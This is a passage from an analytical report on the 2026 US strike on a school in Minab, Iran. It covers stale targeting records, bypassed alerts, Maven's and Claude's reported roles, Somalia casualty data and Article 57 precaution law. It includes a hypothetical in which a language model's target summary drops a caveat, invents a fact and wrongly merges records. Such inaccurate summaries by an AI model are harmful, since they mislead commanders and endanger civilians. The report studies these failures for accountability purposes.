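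The prosecutor's count is probably the best available because it is itemised and later than most others, although it also comes from an Iranian official. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has documented the victims by name and age. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, although press reports usually call the building a girls' school.

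### How a school stayed in the records as a military site

The site's history is the best-documented part of the case. The dates below come from three summaries of other outlets' reporting. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarises CNN. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg. The Decoder summarises the *Los Angeles Times*.

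| Date | What was there or what happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the Revolutionary Guard base share one compound | The New Arab |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | The New Arab |
| By 2017 | The dividing walls and separate entrances appear complete | Erfan |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from above | Erfan |
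| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a digital intelligence tool | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | The official target database still lists the site as military | The Decoder |

The analyst's note didn't reach the official target database because the tool had no link to it. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. CNN's sources also described a separate surveillance tool that detected the changes, but its findings didn't reach the database either. This may be the same episode.

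The database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees it and is responsible for its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate much of that work. According to The Decoder, the move to MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, an agency spokesperson didn't address either directly and instead cited the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

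Unlike the college at Torvale, the school at Minab appeared in the military's own files, and a reviewer who searched beyond the official database could have found the 2019 note. This is why the delay to MARS matters, although the public accounts don't show that MARS would have imported a note from that tool.

### Which checks could have stopped the strike?

**Warnings in the software** were one of the last chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The sources said this had contributed directly to the strike. According to The New Arab's account of the story, analysts had been unable to update all the information before the attacks began.

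It is not clear how specific the alerts were. If the platform showed the same warning on hundreds of old records, staff could tell that some of those records were probably wrong, but not which ones. An officer would then have had to delay a large part of the opening attack or accept the risk for all of it. If the platform specifically flagged the Minab record, ignoring the alert would be much harder to defend.

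**Vetting** could have exposed the mistake, but no public account establishes whether Central Command requested it. If it did, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have voted on the imagery, and an analyst who opened a picture from 2018 or later would have had a good chance of noticing a playground. The Defense Intelligence Agency would also have voted, but its analysts might simply have consulted their own database. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field after two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

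The compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that US forces had built up over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. The military experts who spoke to Semafor said that people would normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that seemed odd for automated comparison of old and new satellite images. The experts didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab. It offers little protection when the file looks normal, because a person has to notice something odd first.

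**Fresh imagery** seems to have been missing too. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which is far older than the 2015 rules on collateral damage estimation allow. No collateral damage estimate for the Minab strike is public, so staff may have used newer imagery for the estimate than for the target itself.

Even the old imagery might have been enough to raise doubts about the target. The walls, pitch and playground markings were already in place by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Semafor suggests that reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare old and new photographs would have had little reason to doubt the target. The 2018 image weakens this defence, because it could have raised doubts without a comparison. Nobody may have looked closely at that part of the compound, since it was already labelled in the record.

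The no-strike list protects a school only if the school has its own entry. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told members of Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle. His description is hard to reconcile with the walls and the separate entrance. Even if it were right, the 2015 rules would still have required the school to have its own entry. Semafor notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so finding it did not require secret sources.

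A civilian harm specialist might have asked different questions than the targeting staff did. ProPublica describes a former targeting specialist who was a senior adviser in a new Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon then cut most of the programme. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, its staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the whole department, and the Central Command team went from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

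Even a full team might not have reached the file. Bloomberg's reporting does not say how long these reviews took, but as an illustration, at half an hour per target, ten people could review about 800 targets in a 40-hour week, and one person could review 80. More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Ten people would have had a reasonable chance of reviewing most of the list in the weeks before the war, or at least the sites in towns, while one person had to leave out nearly all of it.

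**Final identification** offered the least chance to catch the error. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, so no crew was there to see children in the yard. The governor of Hormozgan province said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No public account mentions a drone or observer watching the school before or during the missiles' flight.

### Did AI cause the strike?

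Within days, critics blamed AI, and Claude in particular, because the attack came soon after the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic. In March, Semafor reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign instead blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists before a war, for missing the school or failing to add it to the database.

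Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for AI. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI among the causes. According to Erfan, Maven had helped cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

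Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since changed Maven to re-review intelligence. Palantir's contract may not have made it responsible for the data or for finding errors in it, but staff could have assumed that Maven checked for stale records while Palantir assumed that someone else did.

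The two accounts are mostly compatible. Semafor's sources explained how the wrong description got into the records and stayed there, while Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it in the final days before the strike. Missing a problem because the software didn't flag it is an error of omission, and it can happen even if the software works as its makers intended.

CNN's report of bypassed alerts is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the target-development platform was warning people about old intelligence, it is odd that some of them were waiting for Maven to do so. The platform and Maven may be separate programs with different users, or the general alerts may not have counted as a flag on the Minab file. One group of sources may also be wrong or shifting the blame. The Pentagon's report could presumably settle this.

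Some headlines give AI a larger role in the strike than the articles themselves do. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, and the French headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* says investigators identified Palantir's AI as the origin. Both articles describe overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

There is even less evidence about language models. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If confirmed, this would be the most direct evidence so far of a language model helping to choose targets. But US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, so the claim may have confused what Claude did with what US forces did using Maven as a whole. Semafor describes a smaller role, in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents. Defense One (2026)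 quotes a Pentagon logistics programmer on the growing use of "a Claude-based system" but clarifies that Claude was one part of Maven. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, based on the analyses available to it, a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

The dates are also evidence against the idea that a language model invented the target. The compound was added to the database more than ten years before the strike, according to The New Arab, long before Maven had any language models. A model could still have summarised the Minab file in 2026 and made an old description sound current. It could also have affected the priority given to the compound. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. No public source reports that a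 model did either of these things at Minab.

The Minab case most resembles the stale fact among the five planted errors. The site had been part of a military compound, and the record still described it that way after the school had its own walls and gate. The case also slightly resembles the wrong merge, because the record treated the school and the compound as one place, although they had once been one. Unlike the planted stale fact, this error was already in the data, so even a perfect summary would have repeated it.

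Lawfare argues that the problem is the Defense Department's own practice, not whether AI was part of the kill chain. This seems right about where the error came from, but it is a less convincing reason to set AI aside, because Maven helped set the pace of the campaign, which affected how long people had to find such an error. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether staff would have struck the school that day without Maven. They would have had the same record, but probably fewer targets to get through.

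### The damage assessment that nobody ordered

A battle damage assessment has three stages. In the first, analysts judge the physical damage, including whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the second, they judge whether the target can still function. In the third, they estimate how the damage has affected the larger system the target belongs to, such as a naval force. CNN describes this last stage as a review of all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

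Analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. An official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, according to a separate July article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Three sources told CNN that the third stage had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it, and that such a review would almost always follow a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the initial review had made it clear that the case needed a thorough investigation by a body outside Central Command, with no ties to agencies that might have had a role in the strike, and that this investigation replaced the third stage. The official said the third stage and the outside investigation could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources said they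 could have.

The official's argument has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database that contained the wrong record and would have been reviewing the results of its own error. But the third stage isn't meant to assign fault. It would have brought together the sources that nobody had compared before the strike, and analysts might then have found other records with the same problem while US forces were still attacking Iran.

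CNN's sources made a similar complaint about the separate investigation. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command "locked down" the information and let only a handful of officers see it, even though it could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. He sees the biggest risk as "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

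A damage assessment comes too late for the people in the building that was struck, but it is an unusually good check on the targeting data, because a strike on a school produces photographs, witnesses and news reports that do not depend on the target folder. Whether the assessment protects people in other buildings depends on how quickly somebody corrects the records.

### Has the Pentagon released its findings?

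On 10 March 2026, a White House spokesperson said that the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and in May Cooper said that the work was nearing its end. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, O'Connor reported. The US official who spoke to CNN attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

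Congress has pressed for the report without success. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, covered one such demand in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a defence bill that would limit Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the report comes out. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, which have now passed. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the State Department does not consider that finding credible.

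### Maven in Somalia

The Minab case is a single strike, whereas The Intercept and Airwars tried to examine many in an investigation published on 18 November 2026. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), relies on Katrina Manson's reporting to date the arrival to December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase. At that time, Maven did image recognition and used no language models.

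Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars's figures for the two years on either side of Maven's introduction. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
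| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but so did much of what would produce them, because there were about 2.4 times as many strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

153 × (25 ÷ 64) ≈ 60

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

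The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five of the later ones (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence that the risk increased. If the risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The counts are also minimums drawn from public reports, so a change in how fully people reported strikes would affect them.

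The bigger obstacle is that several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

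A researcher could separate Maven's effect from that of other factors only by knowing which strikes used it, and that information is classified. Shabibi acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose, which included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle, but looser rules alone would also increase strikes.

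Shabibi also concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to Maven's advocates, who have to support their claim. But the data can't disprove the claim either, because the totals would look the same if Maven had prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. When asked for comment, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny includes no figures.

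According to Manson's book, Maven's first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures can't be applied directly to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If commanders were more willing to experiment there, they may also have checked the software's output less strictly, but the published material doesn't establish this.

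A Maven detection led to a strike in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that he lost an arm in the attack and that his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

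The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not establish that the men inside were labourers on their way home from an olive press. That was the job of positive identification, and the published accounts don't describe what anyone did to identify the men before the helicopters fired.

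## Who has the legal duty to verify a target, and at what stage?

On the broadest reading of the law, everyone who plans, approves or carries out an attack shares the duty to verify the target. The duty starts when staff develop the target and lasts until nobody can stop the weapon. These people keep the duty even when a language model does part of the work. Lawyers disagree about how much checking the law requires when software speeds up the work, and about when a failure to check becomes a crime.

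The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but it accepts a general duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. No rule deals specifically with AI in targeting, as *AI, international law, and the Minab test* points out, so the general rules apply.

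### Article 57, clause by clause

Forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. "Operations" is a wider term than "attacks", so this duty probably covers work on a target folder before anyone has chosen a time to strike. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, distinguishes the duty of constant care from the additional duties of people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks.

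Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Torvale building may have met both conditions in 2022 but meets neither in 2026, so the outdated fact in the model's summary concerns exactly what planners must verify.

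"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time, information and equipment available. Queguiner explains in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the rules on precautions use flexible terms because mistakes are inevitable, but argues that the rules still set clear standards of conduct.

Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Attacking at night is one such precaution.

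**Proportionality.** Planners must not launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty sets no ratio. At Torvale, the commander would weigh the value of destroying a workshop against the risk to its neighbours. Both estimates would be wrong, because the workshop has gone and there are students in the building. Just Security makes the same point about Minab, where a planner who believed the building was an empty military facility could have found the expected harm acceptable, but only on false premises.

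Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, the duty would usually apply to a bomber crew watching the target, but it would not apply to a ship's crew that has launched a missile it can't redirect.

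Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, forces must choose the one where an attack seems least dangerous to civilians. This clause bears most directly on ranking. The depot at Torvale Cross might offer the same advantage as a workshop in the middle of town and have fewer people nearby, but staff are unlikely to compare the two if a model has ranked one 9th and the other 52nd.

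### What if the target's status is in doubt?

Under Article 50, forces must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52, if there is doubt, forces must also presume that objects normally used by civilians, such as houses, places of worship and schools, aren't contributing to military action.

For years, the US Department of Defense rejected a legal presumption of civilian status. The December 2016 version of its Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as quoted in Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The department revised the manual in July 2023, which appears to be the latest public update. Its personnel must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The US reservation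 to NATO's presumption, recorded in the 2021 doctrine, predates this revision.

The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, but the department stressed that the law doesn't prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. The manual gives the department's view, not necessarily that of the whole US government.

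States disagree over how much information an attacker needs. In the legal analysis *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Human Rights Watch director Kumar (2026) notes that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence on protected places and civilians' daily routines before an attack. Under the US manual, attackers should decide in good faith based on the information available at the time. Kumar describes the manual's standard for precautions as due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible.

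A presumption that applies in cases of doubt helps only if someone knows there is doubt. In the Torvale file, the word "possibly" in note A expressed the doubt, but the model dropped that word, so the lawyer and the commander read a summary that gave them no reason to apply the presumption. If they had seen the original wording, the US presumption might have helped more than Article 52. The US presumption covers all objects, while Article 52 covers only those "normally" used by civilians, and a two-storey building with masts on its roof isn't obviously one of them.

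### The duties in the targeting cycle

The numbered rules in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law closely match the treaty. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation with a programme on the law of armed conflict, links the central duty in Article 57 to Rule 15 of the study. The phases and errors in the table are inferences from what staff do at each point.

| Duty | Treaty clause | Customary rule | Main phases | Planted error that could defeat it |
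|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | 57(1) | 15 | 1 to 6 | Any of the five |
| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | 2, 4 and 5 | Stale fact, dropped caveat, invented fact or wrong merge |
| Choose means and methods | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | 3 and 5 | Wrong merge |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | 3 and 4 | Stale fact |
| Cancel or suspend | 57(2)(b) | 19 | 5 | Invented fact, because it gives false reassurance |
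| Warn civilians | 57(2)(c) | 20 | 4 and 5 | Stale fact |
| Choose the least dangerous of similar targets | 57(3) | 21 | 2 and 4 | Skewed ranking |

Verification appears in three phases because a target's status can change after validation. In dynamic targeting, staff must carry out most of these duties within minutes, during the "target" step.

### Who are "those who plan or decide upon an attack"?

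Suppose an analyst accepts the model's summary of the Torvale file, a lawyer reads it and finds no legal problem, and a commander approves the strike. The commander plainly decides on the attack, but the text is less clear about whether the analyst and the lawyer "plan" it.

When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it declared that these duties applied only to commanding officers at battalion level and above, but it withdrew that reservation in 2005. A narrow reading has some appeal because a junior analyst can't choose the weapon or cancel the mission, and it is a stretch to say that someone who updates a general database has planned an attack that others carry out a year later.

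A rule that covered only the commander would miss the people best placed to find the mistake. Just Security argues that under US doctrine, targeting officers, operational lawyers and the commander share responsibility for verification. An analyst who prepares a folder for a particular strike is planning it in any ordinary sense of the word. The lawyer's role is harder to classify because legal advisers recommend and commanders decide, but a lawyer who helps select targets or set conditions for the attack is arguably planning it too.

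Each person's duty depends on what that person is able to do. The Torvale analyst can open all five notes and look for the intercepted call. The lawyer can ask when anyone last observed the building directly. The commander probably can't read every source for every target, but can require staff to compare the summaries with the sources before a target comes up for approval. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to obtain information can extend to the highest levels of command, because a senior commander can take measures, such as updating a whole database, that a junior one has no authority to order.

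Sharing the duty also creates a risk that everyone relies on someone else. If the lawyer assumes that the analyst read the notes, and the commander assumes that the lawyer asked about them, the target may go unverified even though all three had a duty to verify it. Woodcock and Dorsey add that AI systems make it harder to trace afterwards what information each person had or ignored.

Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. Even if they're right, the argument doesn't help the Torvale staff much, because they asked the model to summarise five notes, and summarising a claim that a building is military doesn't verify it. Someone would also have to show that the software could do the required analysis reliably.

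### How far may a commander rely on other people's work?

No commander can personally verify a thousand targets. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, commanders who attack from a distance may rely on intelligence services, but they must still assess how reliable the information is. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) bases much of its argument on this passage and on a report about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia.

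A review committee wrote the June 2000 report for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on targets, and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. Commanders and aircrews have some discretion over which resources to use. The committee also wrote that a small number of failures doesn't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases.

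The committee applied this approach to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US aircraft bombed after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms procurement office. The databases used for checking targets didn't have the embassy's correct location, and no reviewer caught the mistake. The committee thought the aircrew weren't responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information.

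A commander who approved the Torvale strike could similarly argue that the folder looked complete, the lawyer did not object, and nobody raised a doubt. This argument would probably succeed as a defence to a criminal charge.

The same report supports a more demanding conclusion about the force as a whole. A force that adds an untested model to its intelligence system will struggle to show that the system is still effective, even if each commander relied on it in good faith. A commander's reliance also stops being reasonable once there is a specific warning. If an agency had voted nonconcur on the Torvale building, the commander could no longer justify relying on the target folder because it looked in order.

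### Does a faster tool raise or lower what is feasible?

The argument for a lower standard starts with targets that can be attacked only briefly. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for ten minutes before it fires or drives away. A commander who must choose between a quick check and letting the launcher fire can't verify the target as thoroughly as a planner with a month, and the word "feasible" allows for this. If software speeds up the fighting on both sides, commanders will face more of these decisions, and less checking will be practicable for each one.

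By contrast, Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technologically advanced forces can be held to a higher legal standard when their technology makes an additional precaution feasible. Suppose a force has software that can compare old and new satellite images of 1,000 targets overnight. It would find it hard to argue that nobody could have checked a particular building, whereas a force without the software might have a good excuse.

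The time that a model saves points the same way. As an illustration, suppose that writing a target description takes two hours by hand and ten minutes with a model. Staff who then spend half an hour comparing it with the sources still finish 80 minutes earlier than before:

120 − 10 − 30 = 80

If they skip the comparison in order to process more targets, it was feasible and they chose not to do it.

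For fixed targets, the better argument is for a higher standard. The Torvale building can't move, so any time pressure comes from the force's own schedule. For the missile launcher, the enemy has imposed the deadline, and a shorter check may be all the law can demand. Cases in between are harder, such as a fixed air defence site that threatens aircraft already on their way.

Lawyers judge a commander's conduct partly by what a reasonable commander would do. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if very fast approvals become normal, they may start to seem reasonable. This is a prediction about how people will apply the law, and it doesn't give commanders a defence today.

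The Pentagon has cut its civilian harm staff. An officer planning strikes in 2026 can't use experts who have left, so less is feasible for that officer. But senior officials made those cuts, and it would be odd if a state could reduce its legal duties by dismissing the people who carried them out.

These tools could also help forces comply with the law. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites research that attributes half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification, so a tool that reduced such mistakes could save many lives. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI for this purpose. More recently, the Pentagon reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut by 97% the time needed to validate information about civilians near targets. At that rate, a check that staff once reserved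 for a few targets becomes feasible for all of them.

Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They are right that the figure measures only speed. A tool that quickly reports "no civilians" about a college would make things worse, because staff would believe they had taken the precaution.

### Must a commander know a model's error rate?

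Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify now requires commanders to critically assess the reliability of AI systems as well as the targets themselves. Commanders already have this kind of information about weapons. A bomb's accuracy figures come from tests, and certified staff use them to estimate collateral damage. If a measured error is required for where a bomb will land, it seems strange not to require one for a language model's description of the target.

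The main objection is that commanders have never known the error rates of their human analysts. They rely on training, supervision and review, and nobody considers this unlawful. A single percentage could also mislead, because error rates vary widely with the model, the documents and the definition of an error.

The law requires a commander to have some basis for trusting the information, though probably not to know the model's error rate. With a model, unlike a familiar analyst, that basis has to come from testing. So someone in the force should have tested the version in use on realistic target folders and told commanders which kinds of statement to distrust. Without such a test, a commander has little evidence that relying on the model was reasonable. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law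 or military decision support, so a force can't assume that the developer has already done this testing.

If criminal law were the only consideration, commanders would be safer not knowing the error rate. Suppose a force finds that 3% of summaries contain a serious error. A commander who then approves 1,000 targets from summaries alone knows that about 30 of those summaries are probably wrong, which looks much more like recklessness than if the commander had never asked about the error rate. But the force also has a duty to set up an effective intelligence system, and it may be breaching that duty if it avoids testing its tools.

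### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article, but its own policy is to review the legality of new weapons.

People who want targeting software reviewed can rely on the words "means or method". A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and a force that moves from dozens of human-prepared targets a day to hundreds prepared by software has arguably adopted a new one. A review would also happen before anyone uses the tool, when lawyers can still ask for tests or restrictions, whereas Article 57 applies to one attack at a time.

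One argument against reviewing a document summariser as a weapon is that a summary doesn't injure anyone. Armies have used maps, databases and spreadsheets to choose targets for decades without treating them as weapons. If every program that influences a decision needed a review, the requirement would have no clear limit, and lawyers would have to repeat the review whenever a supplier updated its model. The legal test also suits summarisers poorly, because hardly anything about one would make its use unlawful in all circumstances. A reviewer could therefore approve a summariser without learning whether it omits caveats.

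The objection is convincing for a program that only summarises documents, but it gets weaker as the software does more. A system that ranks targets, proposes aimpoints and sends the approved order to a launcher is hard to separate from the weapon, and a review of the weapon that left out the software would be incomplete.

Forces can test their tools without settling this dispute. Völkerrechtsblog notes that Article 57 refers to the means and methods of an attack, while Article 36 refers to those of warfare in general. Even if a summariser doesn't require a weapons review under Article 36, the people who use it for a particular strike must still take feasible precautions under Article 57, which can include checking the tool.

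### Who is responsible when the duty is breached?

**The state** is responsible for violations by its armed forces. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, which matters when many people were involved in the mistake. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the state must make full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate and prosecute where appropriate.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake in targeting breaks the law. On the stricter view, an attack directed at a civilian building violates the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the obligation. Under the US manual, "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself breach the duty of precaution either. If the US view is correct and the belief was reasonable, there may be no violation and no duty to pay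 compensation. Crootof calls this a legal loophole for accidents and proposes a separate system to compensate the victims. The United States has often made payments without admitting wrongdoing.

**Individuals** face criminal liability only if they had the necessary state of mind, and the required state of mind differs between legal systems:

| Legal basis | Mental element | What it would mean for the Torvale commander |
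|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, intentionally attacking civilian objects | Intent and knowledge | No liability if the commander believed the building was a workshop |
| Case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal | Intent or recklessness | Possible liability for knowingly taking a serious, unjustified risk |
| Usual US military reading of "willfully" | Deliberate conduct | No liability for recklessness alone |
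| Article 92 of the US military code, dereliction of duty | Negligence can be enough | Possible liability for failing to perform a known duty to check |

The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Just Security considers Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice the most realistic route to a prosecution, since it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. But only uniformed service members can be charged under it, so it wouldn't cover a civilian intelligence analyst or a contractor.

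Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates. According to Just Security, this probably wouldn't work for a database error, because a commander would have to know of the violation or consciously disregard clear information about it. But that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, and military commanders can be liable if they "should have known". The doctrine still wouldn't reach most targeting mistakes, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime.

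**The developer** has the most legal protection. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon attacks, and a company that sells a general-purpose model usually does neither. A contractor who sits in a targeting cell and drafts target folders, however, may count as planning attacks. In principle, employees could be liable for assisting a war crime, but a prosecutor would at least have to show that they knew what they were assisting. Victims are also unlikely to succeed in suing over a defective product because, according to Crootof, US military contractors are indemnified from product liability. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians therefore bear the losses from defects, which weakens developers' financial incentive to find them. Shoker and Dorsey propose that states prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law, and that developers supply the information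 needed to judge this.

### Did the Minab strike break the law?

Most published legal analyses conclude that the strike on the school violated the law of armed conflict, or probably did. In a joint statement on 2 April 2026, which Kumar quotes, more than 100 US-based experts concluded that it probably did. Just Security identifies two separate violations. The missiles hit a civilian building, which breaches the rule of distinction, and staff failed to verify a fixed site whose change of use was visible in commercial satellite images. The second is harder to defend because the good-faith argument depends on a reasonable belief, and the target didn't have to be attacked on the first morning of the war, so staff could have checked a newer image first.

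The duty to cancel or suspend may also matter. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound in succession, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. If US staff could see the result of the first strike in time to stop the others, failing to stop them could be a further violation. If the missiles were already on their way and nobody was watching, the question is whether staff should have arranged for someone to watch.

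Iran also had a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the possibility that the authorities failed to do so, since the school stood next to an obvious military target. Such a failure wouldn't release the United States from its own duty to verify the target.

Whether the strike was a war crime is much more disputed. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) starts from the point that not every violation is a war crime. In September the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". "Reasonable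 grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the United States had not answered the mission's requests for information.

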